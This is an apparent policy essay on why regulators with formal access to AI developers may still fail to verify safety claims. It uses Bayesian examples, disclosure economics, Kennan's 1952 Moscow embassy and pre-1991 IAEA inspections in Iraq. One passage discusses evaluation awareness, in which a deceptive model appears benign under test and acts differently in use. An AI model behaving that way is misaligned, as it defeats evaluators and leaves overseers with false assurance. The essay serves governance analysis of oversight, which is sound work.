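# When regulators have access to AI developers but cannot assess their safety claims

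## What access gives a regulator and what it leaves out

Regulators of hazardous technologies get much of their evidence from the companies they oversee. Aircraft makers run their own test flights, power companies keep the maintenance records for their own reactors, and AI companies run most of the tests on their own models. To check what a company tells it, a regulator needs access, which can mean the right to enter sites, read documents, question staff or run its own tests. But a regulator can have all of these rights and still fail to learn that a company's safety claim is false.

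Writers on AI policy have for some years treated the difficulty of assessing developers' safety claims as an information problem. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), a paper on outside scrutiny of large language models, said that reliable information is close to necessary for good governance but far from sufficient. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) said that AI development is so opaque that policymakers and researchers find it difficult or impossible to assess companies' safety claims, which leaves the checking to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire.

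### Terms

A safety claim is a developer's or operator's statement that a system, or the way they run it, keeps a named risk below a named level. Examples are "this model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon" and "our monitors would catch the model if it tried to break out of its test environment". *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), separates what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence they have that the test supports the claim. For example, if a model did badly on a multiple-choice biology exam, its developer might conclude that it could not help a would-be poisoner. A regulator could watch the exam and confirm every mark without learning whether that conclusion was true.

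Formal access is a right, under a law, a treaty or a contract, to enter, test, read or ask. A channel is a route by which evidence bearing on a safety claim reaches someone who can judge it. It is easy to have formal access without a channel. A right to read every document a company holds helps only if the telling document exists, if somebody finds it, and if that person can see what it means. (A regulator, for these purposes, is any public body that oversees a developer or operator, including a body that can only request and not compel. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.)

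Selected evidence is chosen and supplied by the party whose claim is being tested, and all of it may be true. Informative evidence would probably have looked different if the claim were false. Milgrom (1981) formalized this idea in *Good News and Bad News*. He called a signal neutral when it leaves every observer's beliefs unchanged, and showed that this happens exactly when the signal is equally likely whatever the truth is. A signal is good news if it is more likely the better the true state of affairs is. His example is a period without failure in a system whose failure rate is unknown. A favourable safety report is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have been harder to produce for an unsafe system. An independent source of evidence is one that the company under inspection does not control.

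### Who has access to frontier developers

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models by agreement with the companies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) records an early example, in which some developers promised British officials "early or priority access" to models for safety research. The European Union has legal powers under its AI Act. Private assessors work under contract, and some have begun to work inside the companies. OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors in November 2026, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the terms weaker than the company's chief executive had promised.

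Private auditors and evaluators are set to get more access to AI developers. In late September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described the evaluators' position as lopsided, with no uniform rules to rely on and possible conflicts of interest with the companies they assess.

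It also matters when outsiders get access. Until recently, they often tested only the final checkpoint, the version of a model that the company was about to release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Such a test cannot show what the model did during internal deployment, the company's own use of it, which often starts long before release. It also cannot assess the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo tests models for a living and wants the deeper access it argues for, so its argument deserves some skepticism. The basic point still holds, because testing the finished model doesn't show how an earlier version behaved.

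*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article published that month by the think tank Brookings, starts from the companies' commitments to let outside evaluators into their operations and examines how to ensure that the results are useful. The commitments don't settle that question, as a simple calculation shows.

### What a clean report is worth

Take a regulator that puts the chance that some AI system is unsafe at 20 per cent before it has looked at anything. It then receives a clean report: the system passed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, requires two more numbers, namely how often a safe system would yield a clean report and how often an unsafe one would. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

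Suppose 200 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and developers choose which test results go into their reports. All 800 safe systems get clean reports. So do 190 of the unsafe ones, or 95 per cent, because an unsafe system will do well on some of its many tests, and its problems are rarely so obvious that no choice of results can hide them. Of the 990 systems with clean reports, 190 are unsafe, which is 19.2 per cent. A regulator that uses its access to read a clean report therefore lowers its estimate of the chance that the system is unsafe only from 20 per cent to 19.2 per cent, even though everything in the report is true.

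Suppose instead that someone outside the developer's control runs a check that catches 70 per cent of unsafe systems and never raises a false alarm. All 800 safe systems pass, along with 60 unsafe ones. A system that passes therefore has a 60 in 860 chance of being unsafe, or about 7 per cent.

Both results come from one formula. If *c* is the chance that an unsafe system yields a clean report, and safe systems always yield one, then

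P(unsafe, given a clean report) = 0.2*c* / (0.2*c* + 0.8)

and everything depends on *c*.

| Where the clean report comes from | *c* | Chance that the system is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No report yet | – | 20% |
| The developer picks the results | 95% | 19.2% |
| An independent check catches 70% of unsafe systems | 30% | 7.0% |
| The same check, but half the systems it would have caught recognise the test and behave well | 65% | 14.0% |

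A regulator learns little from additional reports selected by the developer. If these reports were statistically independent of each other, the regulator would need 24 clean ones to learn as much as it learns from one independent check. They are unlikely to be, because a developer that can find one flattering result for an unsafe system can probably find another, so later reports may add almost nothing to the first.

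Access can leave a regulator with a worse estimate of the risk than it would have had without access. A regulator that mistakes evidence selected by the developer for an independent check will put the risk at 7 per cent when it should still put it at 19. A colleague without access, who still believes 20 per cent, is closer to the correct estimate.

The last row of the table covers evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition can change how the model behaves. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that it could undermine the evidence from an evaluation, because a deceptive model could appear benign when tested and act differently in use. In the invented example, awareness in half the relevant cases doubles the remaining risk from 7 to 14 per cent, even though no one at the developer has hidden anything.

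The example also assumes that evaluators know their catch rate, *c*, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in the same story that results become noisier as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to many interacting agents. Without some estimate of *c*, a regulator with a clean report cannot tell whether the right answer is nearer 7 per cent or 20.

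### When silence gives a company away

An argument from economics suggests that selective disclosure should matter less than this, because a suspicious audience can infer what was withheld. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may be vague or say nothing, but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have gained by promising at least seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty.

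A seller with 100 apples in the box wants buyers to know it. Buyers can therefore infer that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak up too, and the same reasoning repeats for each lower number. Because buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what they hear, every seller with at least one apple does best by stating the true number. Economists call this process unravelling.

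Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, who can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. A buyer who can tell that something is missing assumes it is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that bears on the decision. Milgrom gave a regulated firm and its regulator as another example. If the argument held for AI, a regulator would assume that any developer that withheld its bioweapons test results had failed the test. Every developer that had passed would therefore publish, and the regulator would need hardly any powers of entry.

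This depends on several conditions, most of which frontier AI meets poorly. One is that the claims can be checked. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can verify after the sale, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Many AI safety claims are also too vague to verify.

The audience also has to be able to take everything in. Milgrom showed that when a buyer can absorb only *k* of the available facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the *k* most favourable. The buyer is not fooled, and assumes that the hidden facts are no better than the worst one shown. But this buyer knows how many facts there are. Ten good results are reassuring if they are the best of twelve, but not if they are the best of five hundred. A regulator that has time to review only ten, and does not know how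 many others exist, cannot tell which case it is in.

Most important, the audience has to know what evidence exists. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom mentioned that one could relax this assumption by making the amount of data uncertain, but he did not develop the idea. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not reduce the firm's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders cannot be sure the manager has any information. Because some managers are silent when they have nothing to report, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is withholding bad news.

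A developer with a bad test result has good reason to hide that it ran the test, because the regulator may then take it for a developer that never ran one. Suppose, as before, that the prior chance of a system being unsafe is 20 per cent, that a test would settle whether it is safe, and that the regulator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that any given developer has run it. Of 1,000 developers, 500 never ran the test, and 100 of those have unsafe systems. Of the 500 that did, 400 got a good result and published it, while 100 got a bad one and kept quiet. That makes 600 silent developers, 200 of them with unsafe systems, so a silent developer has a one-in-three chance of having an unsafe system. If the regulator knew that every developer had run the test, it could be certain that a silent developer's system was unsafe. If it thought only one in ten had run it, silence would raise the chance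 only from 20 per cent to about 22.

It follows that a regulator can gain a good deal just from learning that a test took place, even before it sees the result. In a later model by Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a firm's threshold for disclosing information falls as investors become more likely to find out whether the firm has received it. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) found that public information can lead a manager to disclose more voluntarily, contrary to the common intuition that it would replace disclosure. If that also holds for AI developers, an independent source of information would be useful partly because it would lead the company to disclose more. However, these papers model managers and stock markets, and a regulator does not set a share price, so applying their results to regulators is an analogy.

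In drug regulation, the regulator can see clinical trials as they happen. A company that wants to study a new drug in people in the United States has to register it with the Food and Drug Administration. According to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), the agency observes the trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company does. Hospitals, funders and outside statisticians also know that a trial is under way, so a company would struggle to run one on thousands of patients in secret. Carpenter and Ezell count this visibility of testing among the conditions that approval regulation depends on, and they argue that frontier AI does not fit several assumptions of that kind of regulation. An AI developer can test a model on its own servers without anyone outside the company knowing.

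### How a company can shape what there is to find

In the examples so far, the developer has only chosen among existing results. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to describe a wider set of practices, of four types.

One is information generation, which means influencing what research happens and how. This undermines formal access the most, because a regulator with the right to read every document still cannot read a study that nobody carried out. Information visibility is control over what the firm shares, which for Ezell and Bucknall includes sharing inside the firm as well as outside it. An inspector may therefore question an employee who answers honestly but has never seen the troubling result. Perceived information credibility concerns how people interpret risk evidence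 and whether they trust it. In terms of the arithmetic, this means trying to change the regulator's estimate of *c*, for instance by persuading it that an in-house test is stricter than it is, or that an outsider's alarming result came from a badly designed experiment. Information acknowledgment means avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. If a firm's managers never write down that a hazard exists, an inspector will find no memo about it.

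The types come from the record of other industries, and an incentive to hide something is no proof that a particular AI company has hidden it. Even so, the scheme is useful for seeing how little some remedies touch. A right to demand documents works against control over visibility and does almost nothing about research that never took place. Ezell and Bucknall set out seven groups of policy options:

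- better scientific oversight;
- changes to liability and immunity rules;
- moving risk assessments outside the firm;
- limits on confidentiality protections;
- protection for people who report risks, such as whistleblowers;
- wider legal privileges;
- mandatory experiments.

Of these, mandatory experiments most directly address the problem of the missing study. The regulator would also know that a result exists, which Dye's silent manager has to conceal. Protection for people who report risks opens a channel that the firm's management does not choose.

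### Five questions to ask of any inspection

Outsiders who have access to a place and must judge someone else's assurance can face the same difficulties, whether the place is an embassy, a reactor or an AI company. Five questions help reveal these difficulties.

1. Who chose what the inspectors saw? If the answer is the company, a clean result may be close to neutral in Milgrom's sense, however much material there was. The choice includes which version of a system the inspectors examined, and when.

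2. Could they understand it? Kolt and colleagues list technical competence among the things a government body needs before it can use what developers report. The state of the science matters here as well as the quality of the staff. Drug regulators often know where to look for harm, as Carpenter and Ezell note, because there is a large body of research on, for example, how medicines damage the liver. Evaluators of AI have no comparable list.

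3. Could they speak to staff privately? Employees often know which tests the company ran and which results it left out, and that is the knowledge an outsider reading the official file lacks. If a manager sits in on the conversation, the answers may become selected evidence too.

4. Had they an independent source? It might be a test of their own, a second witness, or records that somebody else keeps. In the worked example, this is the difference between 19 per cent and 7.

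5. Could a doubt reach someone able to act? Kolt and colleagues ask that the government bodies receiving reports have the legal authority and resources to respond, and the independence to do so impartially. An inspector may read the evidence correctly and conclude that the claim is probably false. If the inspector's superiors do not want to hear it, or have no power over the company, the system goes on running as before.

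## The US embassy in Moscow in 1952

When George Kennan arrived in Moscow as American ambassador in May 1952, he knew more about the Soviet government than almost any other American. He had trained as a Russian specialist in Riga and at the University of Berlin, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004). In an interview for the National Security Archive (1996), he recalled arriving in Moscow in late 1933 as interpreter to the first American ambassador to the Soviet Union. He worked at the embassy until 1937 and again from 1944 to 1946.

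Although an embassy does not carry out inspections, Kennan's job had something in common with a regulator's. He had to judge whether the Soviet government's statements about its intentions were true, while that government controlled most of what he could see. Both governments recognised his right to live in Moscow, call on the foreign ministry and report home in secret. Yet in August he wrote to President Truman that there was "no real channel for any exchange of views". *The Moscow Embassy of George Kennan and American Diplomacy* (Raikova, 2022), a study based on the Russian foreign ministry's archive, quotes the letter.

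### Five guards and four meetings

Five state security officers went with Kennan whenever he left the embassy grounds. In his memoirs, which Raikova quotes, he described three of them walking close behind him while the others followed in a car at walking pace. One officer swam beside him when he went swimming, and when he went to the theatre, five people in the row behind lost their seats to the guards. He did not find the officers hostile, but any Russian who spoke to him had to do so in front of them.

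Few Russians tried. The authorities suppressed attempts to talk to local people and barred foreign diplomats from travelling around the country. Soviet citizens had often worked at the embassy as cooks, drivers and maids, but by 1952 nearly all the staff were foreign, and the embassy was asking the ministry for visas for a Danish steward and a Danish cook. Even servants kept their distance, Kennan said that September, in remarks reported by the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1952). (An AI company can limit its outside assessors in a milder way, by deciding which employees they may speak to.)

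Kennan's contact with officials was hardly better. He met the foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinskii, four times in four months, never for long, and the two sides otherwise exchanged written notes. More meetings might not have helped. In a telegram of 30 July, Kennan (1952) called Vyshinskii a "relatively powerless and uninformed cut-out", meaning a go-between who passes messages without knowing what lies behind them. He thought the previous minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had been the one who mattered. By replacing Molotov and isolating the diplomats, Kennan believed, the Soviet government had in effect broken off relations with the West without taking the blame. He also thought Soviet leaders expected Western governments to put up with this because those governments wanted whatever scraps of intelligence they could pick up in Moscow.

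Small matters sometimes went smoothly. Raikova found that when an American trading company sued over 35 barrels of spoiled caviar, the Soviet side promptly handed over the shipping documents. But when two embassy employees wanted to marry Soviet women, the ambassador had to raise it with the foreign minister in person and got an evasive answer.

American decisions caused some of the isolation. Kennan had left for Moscow without instructions from Truman or the secretary of state, Dean Acheson. He never asked to see Stalin, partly because he had nothing to say on his government's behalf and partly because the British ambassador had been waiting seven or eight months for an appointment. In 1979 Kennan conceded that this might have been a mistake. American intelligence agencies were also encouraging embassy staff to spy, which Kennan thought damaged ordinary diplomacy and endangered the staff.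 That gave the Soviet government a reason for some of its restrictions, though hardly all.

### The remark in Berlin

On 19 September 1952, Kennan stopped in West Berlin on his way to a meeting of American diplomats in London. A reporter at the airport asked whether the embassy had many social contacts with Russians. Annoyed, he replied that Germany had interned him for several months during the war and that the treatment in Moscow was about the same, except that he could walk the streets there under guard.

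*Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, called Kennan a slanderer on 26 September. On 3 October the Soviet government declared him *persona non grata*, meaning it would no longer accept him as a diplomat, and demanded his recall. Acheson said publicly that most of the world would recognise the remark as true. Kennan did not regret its substance, although he admitted to the State Department that he could have put it less emotionally.

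Kennan lost his post for describing in public how little use his access was. A host that can withdraw access gives its guests a reason to keep quiet about bad conditions. The American government had few good replies. Senator William Knowland urged Acheson to expel the Soviet ambassador and withdraw recognition of the Soviet Union. Acheson answered that breaking relations was a matter of the utmost seriousness, according to a note by the State Department's Office of the Historian. A break would also have taken away what the United States could still learn from its embassy in Moscow.

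Soviet officials had watched Kennan closely for four months and still produced a caricature of him. After the Berlin remark, Vyshinskii ordered a report on the ambassador. It drew on a book by Annabelle Bucar, a former embassy employee who had taken asylum in the Soviet Union, and on Ralph Parker, a pro-Soviet British journalist. Parker claimed that on Victory Day in 1945 Kennan had said spitefully that the war was only beginning. Kennan's account was that he had said Soviet citizens still had much to endure before the country recovered. The report called him a "rampant reactionary" and attributed pro-Nazi views to him, which Raikova judges a gross mistake. The ministry may simply have wanted a case for expelling him. Either way, the report relied on hostile witnesses, and the surveillance did nothing to correct it.

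### What the embassy could still learn

Kennan could read newspapers, look at the streets and study the wording of official notes, and he learned more from some of these than from his meetings. *RUSSIA*, a short news item in Time, describes how he came across posters for the annual air force celebrations on a guarded walk that summer. They showed Soviet fighters attacking American aircraft, apparently in real incidents, including the shooting down of a US Navy plane over the Baltic in 1950. The Kremlin had never directly admitted shooting these planes down. The posters were useful evidence because they were made for Soviet citizens, and their makers had no reason to tailor them to an American ambassador.

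The embassy could also collect some facts independently, with its own equipment. American diplomats complained that Soviet radio stations were interfering with American-sponsored ones, and in July they listed five stations with the date and time of each case. The Soviet side replied that it complied strictly with the international frequency register. To one complaint it answered that the station did not exist. The embassy could still be sure of the interference, but it could not find out who had ordered it or why.

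Soviet intentions were much harder to judge. In a letter of 6 June to Matthews, a senior State Department official, Kennan (1952) tried to explain a sudden and unusually violent propaganda campaign against the United States. (The State Department later published this letter and the July telegram in its series of diplomatic documents, *Foreign Relations of the United States*.) He considered four explanations. Soviet leaders might be worried about public apathy. They might be preparing people for a severe test, such as a war. One faction in the Kremlin might have defeated another. Or the campaign might be connected with his arrival and the prospect of serious talks.

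He had decent evidence for the first. The campaign contained almost no Marxist theory and concentrated on stirring up physical loathing of Americans, so he inferred that it was aimed at ordinary people and that the leadership was worried about their mood. He had read the public material carefully and knew what Soviet propaganda usually looked like.

The possibility of war mattered most, and Kennan's argument about it depended heavily on his own estimate of what he would have seen. He reasoned that a government expecting war soon would do more than print propaganda. The embassy had seen none of the other steps, and he thought it unlikely that they could all take place without some hint reaching it, even in its isolation. To illustrate with invented numbers, if he had first put the chance of imminent war at 10 per cent, and the embassy had a 90 per cent chance of noticing real preparations,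 then seeing none would lower the chance of war to about 1 per cent. If the embassy had only a 30 per cent chance of noticing them, the chance of war would fall only to about 7 per cent. Kennan believed he was nearer the first case. The embassy had no good way to check, because the restrictions that might hide preparations also kept it from learning how much else it was missing.

Kennan wrote that there was "no real evidence" for the third explanation, a policy struggle. The leaders probably had differences of opinion, he wrote, but he saw no sign that anyone's political fortunes had become tied to them. Less than eight weeks later, in the telegram of 30 July, he thought it probable that disagreements over foreign policy had become mixed up with a struggle over who would succeed Stalin. He named Georgy Malenkov and Lavrentiy Beria as the main backers of the hard line, and suspected that the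 dissatisfaction was centred on Molotov's circle.

His June view may have been right, or his July view, or neither. He justified the change mostly by reasoning about what Soviet leaders must be feeling, and he also cited signs of pro-American sentiment among intellectuals and the public. He said he felt "instinctively" that his own policy of leaving the Soviet government alone was having a good effect. To his credit, he told Washington that much of the telegram rested on "intuition rather than demonstrable proof".

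We can compare some of this with Soviet archival records of what was going on inside the ministry. The Korean War was in its third year, and armistice talks had stalled over prisoners of war. On 23 July Kennan had sent a note complaining about the treatment of prisoners in North Korea and asking the Soviet government to use its influence. According to Raikova, the ministry's first draft reply accused American forces of mass shootings of prisoners and refused to pass the request on. Later drafts were milder. The final text, which Stalin approved on 29 July, still rejected Kennan's complaint but offered to inform the Chinese and North Korean governments out of courtesy. Raikova suggests that the softening could be indirect evidence of Soviet interest in ending the war quickly.

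The day after Stalin approved that text, Kennan cabled that the stalemate in Korea had on balance suited the Soviet government and that an armistice alone would probably serve it no better, though the balance was close and could change at any moment. The softening does not prove him wrong, since the ministry could have had many reasons for it. But the drafts, held in an office in the same city, bore directly on the question he was trying to answer. He could eventually read only the final reply, without the wording the ministry had struck out.

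Kennan later guessed that Stalin had personally started the move to expel him. The papers Raikova examined do not support this. They show Vyshinskii preparing the note, unsure whether to include the phrase *persona non grata*, and asking Molotov for approval. The papers may be incomplete, because Stalin did not always leave a written order. Earlier that year he had given permission by telephone for Kennan's plane to fly to Moscow, and historians know this only because an official wrote it down.

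### The long telegram

Kennan's career is the best argument that an expert can do without contact. On 22 February 1946, while running the embassy in the ambassador's absence, he sent Washington the "long telegram", an analysis of Soviet behaviour that became a foundation of containment, the American policy of resisting the spread of Soviet power. American Heritage's *From World War to Cold War* recounts that a routine Treasury question about Soviet reluctance over the World Bank prompted him to write it.

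Kennan could make his basic argument from public sources. In the opening of *Excerpts from Telegraphic Message from Moscow of February 22, 1946*, he set out the Soviet outlook as official propaganda presented it. He quoted Stalin telling a delegation of American workers in 1927 that a socialist and a capitalist centre would form and fight for command of the world economy. Kennan added the judgement that such statements should be taken seriously, and an account of how they fitted the Soviet government's conduct.

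Expertise and public documents were enough in 1946 but not in 1952, mainly because the questions were different. The long telegram dealt with lasting features of the Soviet system. A government that teaches its officials the same doctrine for twenty years leaves a large body of evidence that would be hard to fake. In 1952 Kennan wanted to know why a propaganda campaign had started that spring and who in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, opposed whom. The answers to questions like these may exist only in a few conversations or a file of drafts. An expert can say which answers are plausible, and Kennan produced four good explanations for the campaign, but he had very little evidence to help him choose between them.

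Kennan's isolation also differed between the two periods, though perhaps less than it might seem. In Berlin he was irritated that a reporter did not know about restrictions that, as he later put it, had existed for at least two decades. But in his June letter he warned against supposing that nothing had changed. In the 1930s and during the war, he wrote, Soviet officials had taken some care to keep the normal diplomatic channel working in case they needed it, but that caution now seemed to have gone.

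Kennan's expertise on the Soviet system came partly from earlier access, when he lived in Moscow in the 1930s and served there at the end of the war. Such knowledge goes out of date, and an expert who cannot talk to anyone has few chances to discover which parts are no longer true. Kennan defended his intuitions by saying that earlier ones had generally proved close to the truth. That is a reasonable argument for listening to him, but it would be stronger if someone else had recorded how often he was right.

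Even very good access may leave intentions unclear. In March 1952 the Soviet government proposed a peace treaty with a united Germany. Raikova notes that seventy years later, with many Soviet papers open, historians still disagree about whether the offer was sincere or propaganda. A company's claim is easier for a regulator to check when it concerns something that happened, such as whether the company ran a test and what the result was. An expert may know that tests of that kind often fail, but somebody has to look at the records or ask a person who was there to learn whether this company ran one.

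### Teams that could go and look

The same governments had already agreed to a different kind of access in occupied Germany. Under agreements from 1946 and 1947, Britain, the United States and France each kept a small military liaison mission in the Soviet zone, and the Soviet Union kept missions in the three western zones. The Soviets issued 31 passes to the British mission, 18 to the French and 14 to the American. The missions' official purpose was liaison between the occupying armies, but they spent much of their time collecting intelligence.

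The American agreement allowed mission members to travel freely without escort or supervision, except to places where military units were stationed. Small teams, often just an officer and a driver, drove around East Germany on routes and at times they chose, watching roads, railways and training grounds. Soviet commanders closed off part of the country, including some of the most interesting places, by marking permanent restricted areas on maps and declaring temporary ones. A sudden closure could also be a sign that something was about to move there.

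This would have helped with the second of Kennan's four explanations. An army preparing to attack in Europe would have had to move troops, fuel and ammunition through East Germany, and teams on the roads had a fair chance of noticing. If they saw nothing unusual, that was better evidence that no attack was being prepared than an embassy under guard could provide. The teams could not help with the third explanation, because they could not observe disagreements in the Politburo.

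The work was dangerous. In March 1984 an East German truck rammed a French mission car and killed Philippe Mariotti, a warrant officer. On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry near Ludwigslust shot Major Arthur Nicholson of the American mission, who had been examining a tank shed. Soviet soldiers kept his driver from giving him first aid, and Nicholson died. The American and Soviet governments disagreed about whether he had been in a restricted area.

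The missions nevertheless continued until Germany reunified in 1990. Reciprocity probably helped protect them, because the Soviet Union would have lost its own teams in West Germany if it had expelled the Western ones. A regulator has nothing similar to offer a company, so if the company dislikes what inspectors find, only a law or a contract stops it from shutting them out.

### A faster line

The diplomatic channel was also slow, a problem the Moscow–Washington hotline addressed. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive because they had to be coded, translated and passed through embassies. On the last day of the crisis, Khrushchev had his reply read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline as a direct link for emergencies. It was a teletype circuit, which carried written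 text rather than voice.

A hotline is useful when each side might misread an accident or a troop movement and has little time to ask about it. It could have solved part of Kennan's problem, because messages would no longer have had to pass through a minister who might not know what they were about. But the sender still decided what to say, and a leader who wanted to deceive the other side could do so faster. The hotline gave neither government a way to check whether a message was true.

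On 18 October 1962, in one of the most important meetings of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, assured Kennedy at the White House that Soviet military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Kennedy heard this without delay, through an interpreter, and could question Gromyko freely. But he knew the claim was false only because an American U-2 spy plane had photographed the missile sites four days earlier.

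## Nuclear inspectors in Iraq before 1991

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, had a right to carry out inspections in Iraq in the 1980s, unlike Kennan in the Soviet Union. Its inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad every April and November. In November 1991 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that their reports had shown no significant diversion of the material under inspection, but that Iraq had nevertheless been trying to develop a nuclear weapon (Hansard, 1991). Iraqi scientists had done much of that work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not enter.

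### Correct and complete

Iraq had been a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) since 1969. A state that joins without nuclear weapons promises not to acquire any, and agrees to let the IAEA check all the uranium and plutonium in its peaceful nuclear activities. These checks, known as safeguards, start with a declaration to the IAEA that lists the state's nuclear material and gives the design of the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then compare the list with what is there by counting and measuring the material, reviewing surveillance film and examining the seals they left on earlier visits.

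A state's declaration is incorrect if it misdescribes an item and incomplete if it omits one. IAEA officials settled on the words "correctness" and "completeness" in the early 1990s, after a long discussion in director general Hans Blix's office about whether the first implied the second. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, recorded this account in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews with former inspectors.

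Until 1991, inspectors worked almost entirely on correctness, meaning they verified what a state had declared. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) explains that governments had assumed a state that joined the NPT would keep its promise. Jacques Baute later ran the IAEA's Iraq inspections and had a reason to spread the blame beyond his employer, but the member governments had in fact set the rules.

### How many containers to open

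Inspectors rarely have time to check everything on a long list, so they take a random sample. Suppose a state declares *N* containers of uranium and has secretly emptied *d* of them. If inspectors open *n* containers, each empty one has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping. The chance that all *d* escape is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*) multiplied by itself *d* times. The inspectors choose the largest chance of failure they will accept, β, and solve for *n*:

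n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

With 200 containers, 10 of them empty, and an accepted 10 per cent chance of missing all the empty ones, β^(1/d) is the tenth root of 0.1, or about 0.794. That makes *n* about 41.1, so the inspectors must open 42. The formula is an approximation, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. It assumes that each container escapes inspection independently of the others, which is not quite true. The exact calculation gives 41 here, so the approximation is slightly cautious.

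The Agency calculates *d* from what it calls a significant quantity of material, roughly enough for one bomb. If a state would have to empty ten containers to get that much, *d* is 10. If one container holds that much, *d* is 1, and the inspectors must open 180 of the 200.

Now suppose that all 200 containers on the list are full, and that the state keeps ten more in a building it has never mentioned. The inspectors can open every container on the list and still have no chance of finding the other ten, because they sample only from the list. A regulator that tests AI models has the same problem with a model it does not know exists. In Milgrom's terms, the clean result is neutral about the hidden stock, since the inspectors would have got it whether or not that stock existed.

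### Four places at Tuwaitha

Inspectors could enter two research reactors, a fuel store and a small laboratory for making fuel. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), these took up little more than a quarter of the site. Rich Hooper, an IAEA statistician who took part in 15 of the inspections after the 1991 war, remembered hundreds of buildings there. After Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at the site in 1981, Iraq put earth banks more than 30 metres high around it, which made it hard to see in from outside. The Washington Institute reported that Demetrius Perricos, who led the first team after the 1991 war, was surprised to find a whole research area that safeguards inspectors had never visited.

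The main secret project was uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb needs a much higher proportion. The Iraqi scientists preferred electromagnetic separation, in which a machine called a calutron fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 atoms more sharply, so collectors can catch the two isotopes separately. The United States used calutrons in the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, then abandoned them for a cheaper process.

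In *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, Dillon and Baute put the project's cost at more than three billion dollars. Iraq was equipping one calutron plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a second. Together they would have made about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. Iraq also had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of it imported and some extracted at a fertiliser plant.

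The limited access explains much of the failure. Baute pointed out that even the four inspected places were safe for secret work between visits, because Iraqi staff knew that inspectors came in April and November. But the standard safeguards agreement allowed the Agency to request a special inspection if it considered a state's information inadequate, and this inspection might cover places the state had not declared. Perricos recalled that nobody used this clause, because requesting a special inspection meant accusing the state of something.

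The inspectors also had little to base an accusation on. Hooper said that, in terms of legal authority, the issue was "never physical access" and always information. Some of that information existed. Iraq was shopping abroad for equipment for gas centrifuges, a different enrichment technology, and Baute thought that published sources from the late 1980s gave clear signs of it. Some intelligence services knew something too. But the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, had always held that the staff should not use information that only some states could supply. This was presumably meant to stop countries with spy satellites from steering the inspections, but it also denied the Agency information that might have helped it learn where to look.

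Better information would probably have revealed only part of the programme. Iraq made nearly all its calutron equipment itself, so there were few foreign purchases to notice, and Baute believed hardly anyone outside the core group knew about the work.

### What inspectors found after the war

In April 1991, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687 as a condition of the Gulf War ceasefire. It let the IAEA go anywhere in Iraq without notice, interview anyone and demand any document. Baute called these "dream conditions" for verification. The first team arrived in May and still found no proof of a secret programme.

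The team did find the highly enriched uranium fuel from the reactors, which Iraq had declared before the war. Iraqi staff had moved the used fuel to pits in farmland during the bombing, and they helped the inspectors to measure it. On this point the earlier safeguards reports held up. (In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had started a crash project to make a bomb from this fuel, so the material had been safe only up to a point.)

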